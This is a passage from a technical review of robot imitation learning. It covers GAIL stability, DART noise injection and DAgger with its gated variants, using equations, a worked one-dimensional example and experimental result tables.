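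The performance of AIRL's formula also depended on the setting. It did slightly better than GAIL's on simulated robots whose runs always last 1,000 steps, but poorly on the small games, which can end early. Chirra and colleagues suggest that its mostly negative rewards taught the learner to end the game quickly.

### Why GAIL's training does not settle

These remedies came mostly from experiments. *C-GAIL* examines whether GAIL's training could stay at the desired result if it got there. At that point, the learner's policy equals the expert's and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere.

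GAIL training generally does not settle at the expert's policy, because its objective includes a bonus for random actions, $\lambda H(\pi)$. When the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, every action earns the same reward from it. The learner can then gain only by acting more randomly, so its policy drifts away from the expert's. Setting $\lambda=0$ removes the drift, and Ho and Ermon did this for most of their results. But *C-GAIL* treats the bonus as essential for exploration, and without it training may never reach the expert's policy.

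The paper therefore adds two correction terms, together called a controller, to the training equations. One pulls the discriminator's output towards 1/2, and the other cancels the policy's drift. With both terms, training that starts close enough to the desired result converges to it. The proof covers only a simplified problem in which each run lasts one step.

The correction for the policy requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find. The practical algorithm leaves out this correction and only adds a penalty proportional to $(D-\tfrac12)^2$ to the discriminator's objective. This version has no convergence guarantee, even for one-step runs.

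The controlled version of GAIL nevertheless works well in simulation. On the four-legged ant, it scored 2,411 (standard deviation 21), compared with 2,087 (standard deviation 187) for GAIL and 2,408 for the expert. Adding the same penalty to a more efficient relative of GAIL reduced the swings in the ant's score during training about tenfold. However, behavioural cloning matched or beat the controlled version on four of the five tasks, so stable training did not always produce the highest score.

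### Are non-adversarial methods better?

Doing without a discriminator also avoids these problems. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, compared seven methods on four simulated robots, with the same tuning budget for each, and recommended trying non-adversarial methods first. Generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL) performed best overall. It rewards state-action pairs that resemble the expert's and penalises those that resemble the learner's own, using a fixed measure of similarity. Cloning was competitive on the simpler robots.

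| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |

The GAIL scores are surprisingly low, and the version tested used AIRL's reward formula instead of GAIL's own. Two other non-adversarial methods in the study did no better on average than the adversarial ones, so the recommendation is based largely on the results for GMMIL and cloning. GMMIL also needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory, about ten times as much as any other method.

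IQ-Learn, which learns long-term values directly from demonstrations, has had mixed results in later work. Chirra and colleagues found that it did no better than cloning on any of four simulated robots, while DAIL came close to the expert or exceeded it. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* reports that IQ-Learn performed poorly on Atari. According to *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025), IQ-Learn is still partly adversarial when actions are continuous, because it trains the policy against the network that estimates values. This can cause the same instability as in GAIL.

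*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest support for the recommendation. Its method, PIRO, limits how far the reward can change in each round. In theory, no update makes the expert's demonstrations less likely under the learner's policy. This assumes that the policy is exactly optimal for the current reward, which the practical algorithm only approximates.

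With a single demonstration, PIRO scored 5,967 on the ant and 5,955 on the humanoid, compared with 997 and 508 for GAIL. GAIL did better on Hopper, scoring 3,536 to PIRO's 3,362. In this comparison, IQ-Learn beat GAIL on three of five walking and running tasks.

Adversarial methods have also improved. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026), policies trained on a discriminator's reward performed about as well as, or better than, policies trained on a hand-designed reward. Later work therefore supports trying particular non-adversarial methods, such as PIRO, but does not support the general claim that non-adversarial methods are better.

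### Stable training and unstable robots

Training can settle on a bad policy. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL in simulation to play Klask, a table-top game in which magnets under the board move the players' pegs. Training was numerically stable and the discriminator's accuracy stayed between 55% and 60%, but the learner played badly, drifting passively towards the centre. On 99.65% of steps it commanded the highest speed available, five times the expert's limit. Sohm and colleagues caution that this speed difference makes the cause of the failure hard to identify.

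A policy that matches the expert perfectly may still not recover from a push. The GAIL section described a learner that copies the expert within 0.01 of zero and applies no correction further out. From the demonstrated start it behaves exactly like the expert, so the discriminator's best output is 1/2 on every state it visits. In *C-GAIL*'s equations for ordinary GAIL, the policy changes in each state at a rate proportional to how often the learner visits that state. The learner never goes beyond 0.01, so training never corrects the policy there, and a push into that region would send the robot steadily further away. The penalty in *C-GAIL*'s practical version does not help, because it is already zero when the discriminator outputs 1/2.

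The convergence proof in *C-GAIL* therefore concerns training stability, not closed-loop stability, and Abyaneh and colleagues are right to credit VAIL with training stability only. VAIL's smoother reward might help a learner practise recovering from further away, but Peng and colleagues did not test this by pushing the humanoid.

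## DART: adding noise while the expert demonstrates

GAIL, AIRL and VAIL let the learner practise, so it meets unfamiliar states during training. DART instead changes the demonstrations by adding random noise to each of the expert's commands before the robot executes it.

With noise added, a driver like ALVINN's, who always keeps to the middle of the road, would produce more useful data. If the noise turns the wheel slightly to the right, the van drifts and the driver steers left. The recording pairs the off-centre camera image with the driver's intended steering, without the noise. The learner then trains by ordinary behavioural cloning and never controls the robot during the demonstrations.

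### Choosing the noise

Laskey and colleagues reasoned that the noise should resemble the learner's own errors, so that the noisy demonstrations pass through the states the learner will reach. They support this with a bound. As before, let $J$ be the learner's disagreement with the expert, summed over a run of $T$ steps, and suppose that each step contributes between 0 and 1. Then

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{noisy expert's runs}}[J]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner's runs}}[J]\,\big|\;\le\;T\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{learner}}\,\|\,p_{\text{noisy expert}}\big)},$$

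where each $p$ is a probability distribution over whole runs. The left side is the covariate shift that remains when the demonstrations are noisy.

Without noise, a deterministic expert never takes the learner's mistaken actions, so the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless. Gaussian noise gives every action some probability, which makes the divergence finite provided the learner's actions are slightly random too. Laskey and colleagues conclude that noise improves the bound whenever the learner makes errors. This is a modest result, because $J$ cannot exceed $T$ anyway, so the bound is informative only if the divergence is below 2. They do not prove that it gets that low.

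To choose the noise, DART looks for the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that makes the learner's actions most likely under the noisy expert. Let $e_t$ be the difference between the learner's action and the expert's at step $t$. DART minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\Big[\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma+\tfrac12\,e_t^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e_t\Big].$$

The second term is large when the noise is too small to account for the learner's errors, and the first grows when there is more noise than necessary. The best compromise is

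$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}e_t\,e_t^{\top}.$$

DART puts most of the noise into steering if the learner makes larger errors in steering than in speed. When actions are discrete, DART replaces the expert's action with a random alternative as often as the learner disagrees with the expert.

Ideally, the average would cover the states that the final learner visits, but nobody knows those states until the data are complete. DART uses the expert's noisy runs instead and updates the noise in rounds. Since the learner usually makes smaller errors on these runs than on its own, the estimate tends to be too low. DART can correct for this by rescaling it:

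$$\Sigma_\alpha=\frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma.$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$ adds up the variances of all the action components, so $T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$ is the expected squared disturbance over a whole run. The engineer sets $\alpha$ to a guess of the final learner's total squared error. The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The expert gives some demonstrations with the current noise.
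2. The algorithm fits a policy to all the demonstrations so far.
3. It compares this policy's actions with the expert's and computes $\hat\Sigma$.
4. It rescales $\hat\Sigma$ with $\alpha$ and uses the result as the noise for the next round.

After the last round, it fits the final policy to all the data.

### The worked example with noise

In the one-dimensional example, $x'=1.2x+u$, the cloned learner's gain was 0.15 instead of the expert's 0.7 because the demonstration contained only tiny states. If the expert repeats the demonstration while noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs the action, the state no longer settles at zero but varies with a standard deviation of about 0.12. An excursion of three standard deviations reaches about 0.35, or 35 times the original starting value. The sum of squared states, $S$, rises from $1.33\times10^{-4}$ to about 1.3. The regression penalty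 then has little effect, so the learned gain is within 0.001 of 0.7.

DART would add this much noise only with a large $\alpha$. The cloned learner's mean squared error on the original demonstration is $4\times10^{-7}$, so the unscaled estimate gives noise with a standard deviation of only about $6\times10^{-4}$. Replacing the original with a demonstration that has this smaller amount of noise would raise the gain to about 0.19, just short of the 0.2 needed to stop deviations from growing.

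The estimate is low because it measures the learner's errors where they are smallest. On the learner's own run, the typical action error is about 0.23, more than 350 times the estimate. The noise does not have to be that large. Tripling the estimated variance raises the gain to about 0.26, and deviations then shrink by about 6% per step. But we can't tell from the first demonstration whether a factor of 3 will be enough.

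### Tests in simulation and on a real robot

Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated walking and running robots: Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The expert was a trained neural network, and the learner had the same architecture. To make the task harder, they kept only 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration. DART performed about as well as DAgger on all four robots, while cloning did worse on Walker and Humanoid. The gap between the learner's error on its own runs and its error on the training distribution nearly closed with DART and DAgger, but closed more slowly with cloning.

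Data collection was much less risky with DART than with DAgger. On Humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran to collect data received over 80% less reward than the expert. DART also needed about a third of DAgger's computing time, because DAgger retrained its policy after every demonstration. A version of DAgger that retrained as rarely as DART performed much worse on Humanoid.

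These simulations used the unscaled estimate, which was too small in the worked example. It may have been large enough here because a walking robot keeps moving, so its demonstrations do not converge to a single point.

In the physical test, a Toyota robot had to reach a mustard bottle behind other groceries in a cupboard. It pushed the obstacles aside using a policy that relied on camera images. Four people with robotics experience each gave 10 demonstrations without noise, then 30 more for each method. Laskey and colleagues expected large errors from so little image data, so they multiplied the estimated variance by 3 or 6, which they label $\alpha=3$ and $\alpha=6$.

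| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 49% |
| DART, $\alpha=3$ | 79% |
| DART, $\alpha=6$ | 72% |

Each policy had 20 test runs, judged by someone who did not know which method had produced the policy. The gain over cloning is unlikely to be due to chance. With four people and about 80 runs per method, the difference between the two noise levels could plausibly be due to chance, although Laskey and colleagues suggest that the higher level may have been too much for the demonstrators. A run counted as a success once the robot had identified the bottle and cleared a path to it. A preplanned motion then performed the grasp, so the results do not show whether DART helps with grasping.

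### A guarantee for noisy demonstrations

The result by Zhang and colleagues on noisy demonstrations, discussed earlier, is stronger and covers a simpler procedure. The expert gives half of the demonstrations normally and half with random noise of a fixed size $\sigma$, equally strong in every direction. The recorded action is always the one the expert intended. Behavior cloning then trains the learner once on all the data, without any estimate of the learner's errors.

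The proof assumes that the expert is deterministic and responds only to the current state. The expert's closed loop must be incrementally stable, and the dynamics and policies must be smooth, so that their slopes change gradually. If $\sigma$ is below a limit that depends on this smoothness, then

$$\text{trajectory error}\;\le\;\frac{C\,T}{\sigma^2}\times\text{error on the mixed demonstrations}.$$

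Both errors are squared and summed over a run, and the constant $C$ does not depend on $T$. The factor is linear in the horizon even for robots that are unstable without a policy. For such robots, Simchowitz and colleagues had proved that cloning from ordinary demonstrations can make errors grow exponentially. The factor $T$ disappears with enough data and mild conditions on how the learner's errors are distributed.

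The reason is that noise and policy errors affect the robot in the same way. Near the expert's path, a small deviation $\delta_t$ approximately follows

$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(A_t+B_tK_t)\,\delta_t+B_t\,e_t,$$

where $A_t$ and $B_t$ describe how the dynamics respond to small changes in state and action, and $K_t$ describes how the expert's action changes with the state. The term $e_t$ can be either the added noise or the learner's mistake. The noise therefore moves the robot furthest in the directions where the learner's mistakes would also have the most effect, and the expert demonstrates the most corrections there. Control engineers often ask for data that vary in every direction, a condition called *persistent excitation*, but the theorem does not need it.

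#### Clean labels and undisturbed runs

In the worked example, recording the disturbed action rather than the intended one would typically leave the learned gain off by about 0.09. When Zhang and colleagues tested strong noise on HalfCheetah, it improved the policy if they recorded the intended actions but was disastrous if they recorded the disturbed ones.

The undisturbed demonstrations are necessary too. Zhang and colleagues show this with the system $x'=x+u$ in many dimensions and an expert that applies $u=-x$. Without noise, the expert reaches zero in one step and stays there. With noise, each later state is the latest random disturbance. In many dimensions, nearly all disturbances have about the same length, so these states form a shell around zero, with almost none near zero itself.

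A learner can agree with the expert everywhere on the shell and still act wrongly at zero, where the robot will be once the noise stops. The squared trajectory error can then be of order $M^2\sigma^4$, where $M$ bounds the curvature of the policy. In high dimensions, additional noisy demonstrations hardly help, but a single clean one reveals the mistake. Without clean demonstrations, the engineer would have to keep reducing $\sigma$ as the learner improved. With them, larger noise gave better results in the HalfCheetah tests, as long as the expert could tolerate it.

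#### What the guarantee covers

The theorem complicates the claim by Abyaneh and colleagues that DART and similar methods have no out-of-sample guarantee. It bounds the error of this simplified relative of DART even when the learner's mistakes lead to states outside the clean demonstrations. But the bound is an average over the starting states used in training, and its constants are usually unknown for a real robot, so it does not guarantee that a particular policy will recover from a push. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful when a gripper hits an object and the dynamics change abruptly.

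### Is equal noise in every direction good enough?

Laskey and colleagues also tested noise that was equally strong in every direction, known as *isotropic* noise. It performed poorly and led to unsafe policies, which they took as a sign that the noise needs to be optimised. Zhang and colleagues found that isotropic noise worked well, in a benchmark that a later section describes. The two groups used very different amounts, as the total noise variance per step shows:

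| Noise | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, Laskey and colleagues | 6 | 17 |
| Random directions that matched DART, Laskey and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest isotropic level, Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 0.06 |

Laskey and colleagues set the covariance to the identity matrix, which gives every action component a variance of 1, however sensitive the robot is. The Humanoid has 17 action components, so it received a lot of noise. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different experts and versions of the simulated robots, but the differences are large enough to explain the conflict.

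Laskey and colleagues also tested noise in random directions by drawing covariance matrices at random and scaling them to a chosen total variance. At a total of 0.5, the learner performed as well as it did with DART, but much higher or lower totals could make its errors far larger. The amount of noise therefore seems to matter more than its direction. DART's estimate is still useful because an engineer rarely knows the right amount in advance.

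### Experts who hesitate, vary or remember

Both analyses assume the noise does not change how the expert behaves. A programmed expert meets this condition, but a person whose controls keep drifting might slow down or overcorrect, and the learner would then copy those habits.

People may also do the same task in different ways. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (Oh, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot arm that sweeps two objects off a table, where the expert may start with either one. A policy that can represent only one action per state averages the two options and steers between the objects. Its actions are then far from the expert's, so DART's formula sets the noise high, although the expert did nothing wrong. The paper's method instead learns the noise level together with a policy that can represent several actions per state, which keeps the noise small.

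On a real arm, with 10 demonstrations from a human expert, this method succeeded in 91% of the tests. The same type of policy trained without noise succeeded in 51%, and a single-action policy trained with noise succeeded in only 18%. The objects started in one half of a circle on the table during the demonstrations, but could start anywhere in the circle during the tests. This is therefore one of the few pieces of evidence that noise can also help with unfamiliar starting states on real hardware.

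Disturbance injection normally treats every demonstration as equally good, although their quality can vary. *Disturbance-Injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* (2022) gives more weight to demonstrations that achieved more of the task, and tests this on excavation.

Another difficulty is that people rely on memory. They may pause to line up a part and continue only when they feel ready, and a policy cannot infer that readiness from the latest camera image. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure of Zhang and colleagues to a simulated furniture-assembly task, using a scripted expert with this kind of memory. Moderate noise raised the success rate at several settings, even though the expert violated the theorem's assumptions. Too much or too little noise, or too few clean demonstrations, made the results worse.

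They also had to hide the robot's velocity from the policy and show it only one image at a time. Velocity normally indicates where the expert is heading, but under noise it also reflects the random disturbances. With action chunking, the policy also has to predict corrections to noise it has not yet seen, because the later actions in a recorded chunk respond to disturbances that occurred after the chunk began.

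### Estimating the noise without disturbing the expert

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) keeps DART's formula but does not add noise to the expert's controls. It builds on a form of DAgger in which the expert takes over when the policy is about to fail, then hands back control. It uses recordings of these interventions to estimate the noise offline for a diffusion policy.

The method finds $\hat\Sigma$ by giving the policy the recorded observations and comparing its predictions with what the expert did next. Finding $\alpha$ is harder because $\alpha$ depends on how errors build up over a run. If the policy runs freely in a simulator, it may pass an obstacle on the opposite side from the expert, and the distance between their paths is then a poor measure of the policy's errors.

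Wang and Kantor therefore keep the policy close to the expert's path with *partial denoising*, which adds noise to the expert's action and lets the diffusion model remove it. The more noise they add, the further the result can move from the expert's action toward the policy's own choice. They run the simulator at 13 intermediate noise levels and measure how far the robot settles from the expert's path. They then extrapolate to estimate this distance, $W$, for a policy acting alone, and set $\alpha=T\|W\|^2$.

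The method then creates new states around the recorded path and calculates smooth movements back to it, which the expert never demonstrates. This is possible because the correct response is easy to calculate, as it was for Pomerleau's shifted camera images. Here the actions are joint positions, and the method assumes that a simple algorithm can connect two nearby positions.

Wang and Kantor tested it on a simulated three-link planar arm that had to reach a goal among obstacles. Cloning alone succeeded in 68.0% of runs. The table gives the success rates after one and five rounds of interventions. Fixed noise levels are in multiples of the typical joint movement per step.

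| Noise added to the interventions | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 87.3% |
| Fixed, level 4 | 82.7% | 89.2% |
| Fixed, level 16 | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Calibrated | 82.0% | 89.3% |

Over all five rounds, calibrated noise raised success by an average of 2.8 percentage points compared with no noise. It did about as well as the best fixed noise level, which an engineer could find only by trying several. Estimating the noise separately for each moment of the task worked slightly worse than using one pooled estimate, which is further evidence that the exact shape of the noise matters little.

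The best fixed noise level was between 8 and 16 in the first round and had fallen to between 2 and 4 by the fourth. This fits DART's principle that noise should shrink along with the learner's errors. Zhang and colleagues found no need to reduce the noise, but in their procedure the expert supplies the corrections, whereas here an algorithm calculates them.

In a more realistic simulation, a robot arm had to reach a lever inside a cluttered engine. Calibrated noise gave 68.8% success after one round and 63.4% after two, compared with 57.4% and 58.1% without noise. These averages come from three repetitions and have standard errors of 4 to 6 percentage points, so the advantage is uncertain. The expert in both tests was a planning program, and Wang and Kantor have not yet tried the method with people or on a real robot.

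Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) also leave the expert undisturbed in *Beyond Validation Loss*. They train a generative model to produce new pairs of observations and actions. In their simulations, long training normally made policies more reliable from easy starts but less likely ever to succeed from hard ones. The generated data reduced this decline on hard starts without lowering the average success rate.

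### How far from the path the learner can recover

The demonstrations show how to recover only in the region the noise reaches. In the worked example, noise of 0.1 produces data out to about 0.35. A neural network might learn the right correction within that range but a very different one at 2, so a hard push could still start a deviation that grows.

More noise would widen the region, but delicate tasks tolerate little of it. A disturbance that is harmless while a robot arm crosses open space can knock over a cup when the arm is about to grasp it. Zeng and colleagues therefore varied the noise according to the precision needed at each point in the task. Zhang and colleagues also warn that equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

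Random noise is also inefficient at reaching rare but dangerous states. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) replaces it with disturbances chosen to push the expert towards danger, so that the demonstrations show how to escape it. The method improved safety and task performance in simulation and on a small real quadrotor.

DART's noise does not prepare a robot for changed dynamics. The robot learns the expert's gain of 0.7 almost perfectly from the noisy demonstrations in the worked example, but that gain is too small once the system's multiplier rises to 1.8, as in the AIRL section.

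## DAgger and its variants: asking the expert about the learner's own states

DART's noise pushes the expert into states near its own path, but the learner may never visit those states. DAgger instead collects the expert's actions in the states the learner visits.

### One round of DAgger

The algorithm by Ross and colleagues begins with an empty dataset and repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs under a mixture of the two policies. At each step of round $i$, the expert controls it with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner controls it otherwise.
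2. The expert labels every visited state with the action it would have chosen, whoever was in control.
3. The algorithm adds these pairs to all the data from earlier rounds.
4. It fits a new learner to the whole collection by behavioural cloning.

After the last round, DAgger returns the learner that did best in validation. Usually $\beta_1=1$, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations. $\beta_i$ can then halve each round or drop straight to zero. Mixing in the expert helps early on, when a poor learner would otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better one never visits, but Ross and colleagues found that dropping to zero often works best.

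In the worked example, $x'=1.2x+u$, the cloned learner has a gain of 0.15, and the state grows from 0.01 to about 1.3 in 100 steps. The sum of squared states, $S$, was $1.33\times10^{-4}$ in the demonstration and is about 17 in this one rollout. If the expert labels each of the rollout's states with $-0.7x$, the regression penalty hardly matters, and retraining gives a gain within 0.0001 of 0.7.

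So one round is enough, but the robot had to travel to 1.3 to collect the data, about 130 times further from zero than the expert ever went. A real van may have to drive into the ditch before it learns to avoid it. This risk explains the large loss of reward that Laskey and colleagues measured while DAgger was collecting data.

With a mixture in which the expert takes a random half of the steps, the state typically shrinks by about 28% per step and stays close to where it started. The rollout then adds only about $3\times10^{-4}$ to $S$, which raises the gain to about 0.33. Deviations now shrink by 13% per step, so the policy works, but it is still well short of the expert's.

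### What no-regret learning guarantees

The proof treats the rounds as a game of prediction. In round $i$ the algorithm commits to a policy $\pi_i$, and only then sees the loss $\ell_i$, where $\ell_i(\pi)$ is the average disagreement between $\pi$ and the expert on the states that $\pi_i$ visited. (This ignores the mixture, whose effect fades as $\beta_i$ falls.) An algorithm has *no regret* if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight:

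$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;-\;\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)\;\to\;0 .$$

The quantity $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is the learner's error on its own states, which plain cloning cannot measure. The minimum on the right, denoted $\varepsilon_N$, is the best achievable error on all the states collected. If the average of the $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is close to $\varepsilon_N$, at least one learner must have an error about as small on the states it visits.

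Step 4 is a standard no-regret strategy called *follow the leader*, which always picks the policy that would have done best over all rounds so far. Keeping the old data matters because a learner trained only on the latest round could learn to leave the ditch but forget how to drive in the middle of the road. Follow the leader has no regret when the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl. This condition holds for the regularised linear models Ross and colleagues used, but generally not for a neural network's weights.

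#### From error to cost

A small error on the learner's own states limits the cost of the task only if single mistakes are cheap. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then letting the expert finish the run, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to it. Now take a run by the expert and hand it over to the learner one step at a time. Each extra step adds at most $u$ times the chance that the two disagree there. Over $T$ steps, a learner with error $\varepsilon$ on its own states therefore satisfies

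$$\text{cost}(\text{learner})\;\le\;\text{cost}(\text{expert})+u\,T\,\varepsilon .$$

For DAgger, $\varepsilon$ becomes $\varepsilon_N$ plus a remainder that adds only a constant to the total cost, provided the number of rounds is of order $uT$, up to logarithmic factors.

If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant. In the worked example, an action error of $e$ moves the state by $e$, the expert then halves the deviation at each step, and the deviations add up to at most $2e$ however long the run lasts. With $u=3$, 1,000 steps and an error of 0.001, the bound on the extra cost is 3, compared with 1,000 under the quadratic bound for cloning. If the van is in a ditch that no driver can get it out of, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again. The linear bound therefore assumes a recoverable system, which DAgger cannot provide.

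The bound also counts any mismatch with the expert's action as an error, so for continuous actions it fails in the same way as the bounds for cloning. A weaker result still holds for the learner's squared error on its own states, which approaches the best achievable. This bounds the task's cost directly if that cost never exceeds the squared error. As Gao and colleagues point out, these guarantees also depend on a low loss being achievable on the visited states. Ross and colleagues give a version for finite data, but it takes the training error as given and does not limit how large that error can be.

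#### Errors that are not equally bad

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert alike. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of driving beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate. A learner trained mainly to agree with the expert may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

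AggreVaTe learns from costs instead of the expert's action labels. It runs the learner up to a random point, tries an action, and lets the expert finish the run. The total cost from that point becomes the training label for the action. The learner then picks actions after which the expert could still finish at low cost.

Ross and Bagnell also describe a flaw in AggreVaTe. Suppose the expert takes a narrow road between two cliffs because it is shorter than a safer road, but no policy the learner can represent is able to follow the narrow one. AggreVaTe still sends the learner down the narrow road, never the safer one, because it calculates costs as if the expert were driving.

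### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting. In Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the correct joystick position for each game image, and a linear model learned to steer from the image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly identical. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

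A lap has about 1,000 steps, so DAgger's theoretical guarantee requires on the order of a thousand rounds or more. DAgger did much better here than this guarantee implies.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The Mario trained by cloning often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and its recordings didn't show what to do right next to it. DAgger's learners got stuck in the same places, but they received the expert's labels there and learned to get out. They travelled about 3,000 units on stages roughly 4,250 long. Halving $\beta_i$ each round worked slightly better than dropping it to zero (3,030 against 2,980), perhaps because the expert's occasional actions freed Mario early on and made the data more varied.

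The handwriting task was to read words letter by letter, using each predicted letter to help predict the next. Accuracy was 82.0% when the model ignored the previous letter, 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is small because only a small part of the input depends on earlier predictions.

These results show that DAgger corrects the learner's own errors. They provide little evidence about how well the learner handles pushes or unfamiliar starting states, and a crash in a video game does no real damage.

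### Gates that compare the learner with the expert

DAgger's coin toss does not depend on what the learner is about to do. Most later variants replace it with a *gate*, a rule or person that determines when control passes from learner to expert.

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, propose SafeDAgger. They train a second network to predict, from the camera image alone, whether the learner's steering is within 0.05 of the expert's on a scale from −1 to 1. When the network predicts a larger difference, the expert drives, and only those states go into the dataset. Deciding who drives does not require querying the expert, which matters when the expert is a person.

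In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger learned much faster than DAgger from the same number of training examples, and after three rounds its learner drove perfectly on three unseen tracks. The first cloned policy also drove perfectly as long as the gate could hand control to the expert, which was in control 7% of the time without traffic and 11% with it. The expert was a program that knew the position of every car, and a human in its place would have to be ready to take over.

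Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) argued in *DropoutDAgger* that a fixed limit on the difference between the learner's and the expert's actions is too strict on an open road and too loose beside a wall. Their method runs the learner's network many times with some of its units randomly switched off (dropout), and lets the learner act only if a large enough share of the outputs are close to the expert's action. The outputs tend to scatter in states unlike the training data, so the expert takes over even if the average output happens to be right. On the simulated HalfCheetah task, the learner and expert together earned as much reward during training as the expert alone, and the learner improved about as fast as with other versions of DAgger.

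#### Two thresholds

In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) separated the two ideas. The learner is now an ensemble, several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. It may act only if

$$\|\bar a-a_{\text{expert}}\|^2\le\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma^2\le\chi ,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the networks' actions and $\sigma^2$ is their variance. The condition with $\tau$ limits the disagreement with the expert, and the one with $\chi$ limits the learner's doubt.

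To compare the two conditions, they applied each alone to an inverted pendulum, letting the learner act in an equally large part of the state space under each. The limit on doubt let the learner act only near labelled states. The limit on disagreement let it act in scattered parts of the state space, including dangerous regions where learner and expert happened to agree. On HalfCheetah, the limit on doubt also produced better learners for the same loss of reward during data collection. Using both conditions was always the most cautious choice.

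The limit on doubt rests on the idea that low variance among the networks should indicate a safe state. Experts keep away from danger, so dangerous states are rare in the data, and networks trained on the same data give different outputs where data are rare. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this conflates safety with familiarity, and that it breaks down when the expert must regularly pass close to danger to do the task.

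The other step can fail too. In the worked example, suppose ten learners fit $u=-kx$ to the one demonstration. The regression has a single solution, so all ten reach a gain of 0.15 whatever their starting point, and their variance is zero at every $x$. At $x=1.3$ they all apply −0.2 where the expert would apply −0.91, and a gate based on doubt alone would let the robot drift that far. With $\tau=0.01$, the limit on disagreement would return control to the expert at about $x=0.18$, but only because the expert supplies an action at every step.

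Neural networks' predictions usually diverge in states far from their training data, which is why the method works in experiments. But this divergence isn't guaranteed, because networks with the same architecture and data can extrapolate in the same wrong way. Their agreement in an unfamiliar state therefore doesn't prove that they are right.

ThriftyDAgger, as described in the survey by Gao and colleagues, queries the expert when an ensemble disagrees or when the estimated chance of completing the task is low. The added completion estimate addresses danger more directly, although it is itself learned from data.

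### A person at the gate

Human experts find it hard to label the correct actions while the learner is driving. If the wheel does not respond to their steering, they get no feedback and steer badly. If control switches back and forth between expert and learner, the car seems to respond late and the expert overcorrects. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) add in *HG-DAgger* that switching between two policies can destabilise a robot even when each policy would be stable alone.

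In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the learner drive, takes over when it looks unsafe, steers back to a good position and then returns control. The algorithm records labels only while the person is driving.

The person must judge when to take over, because a later takeover teaches the learner more but is riskier. In the worked example, if the person steps in at $x=0.016$, after 10 steps, the recorded recovery raises the gain to about 0.35. Waiting until $x=0.1$, after 47 steps, raises it to about 0.68. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot notice and react to danger quickly.

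Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with parked cars, starting from a policy cloned from 10,000 labels and adding at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger. DAgger became erratic in later rounds, when the learner was in control more often, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the quality of the human labels had fallen. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and DAgger's policy left it once, and each had one collision. HG-DAgger's policy never left the road or collided. Kelly and colleagues caution that these counts come from too little driving to be significant.

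HG-DAgger also learns a threshold for doubt by averaging the ensemble's doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, policies that started in states below the threshold had one-twelfth as many collisions per metre as policies that started above it, and left the road one-twentieth as often. Doubt therefore helps predict risk, but policies that started below the threshold still collided about once every 1,650 metres.

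#### Blending instead of switching

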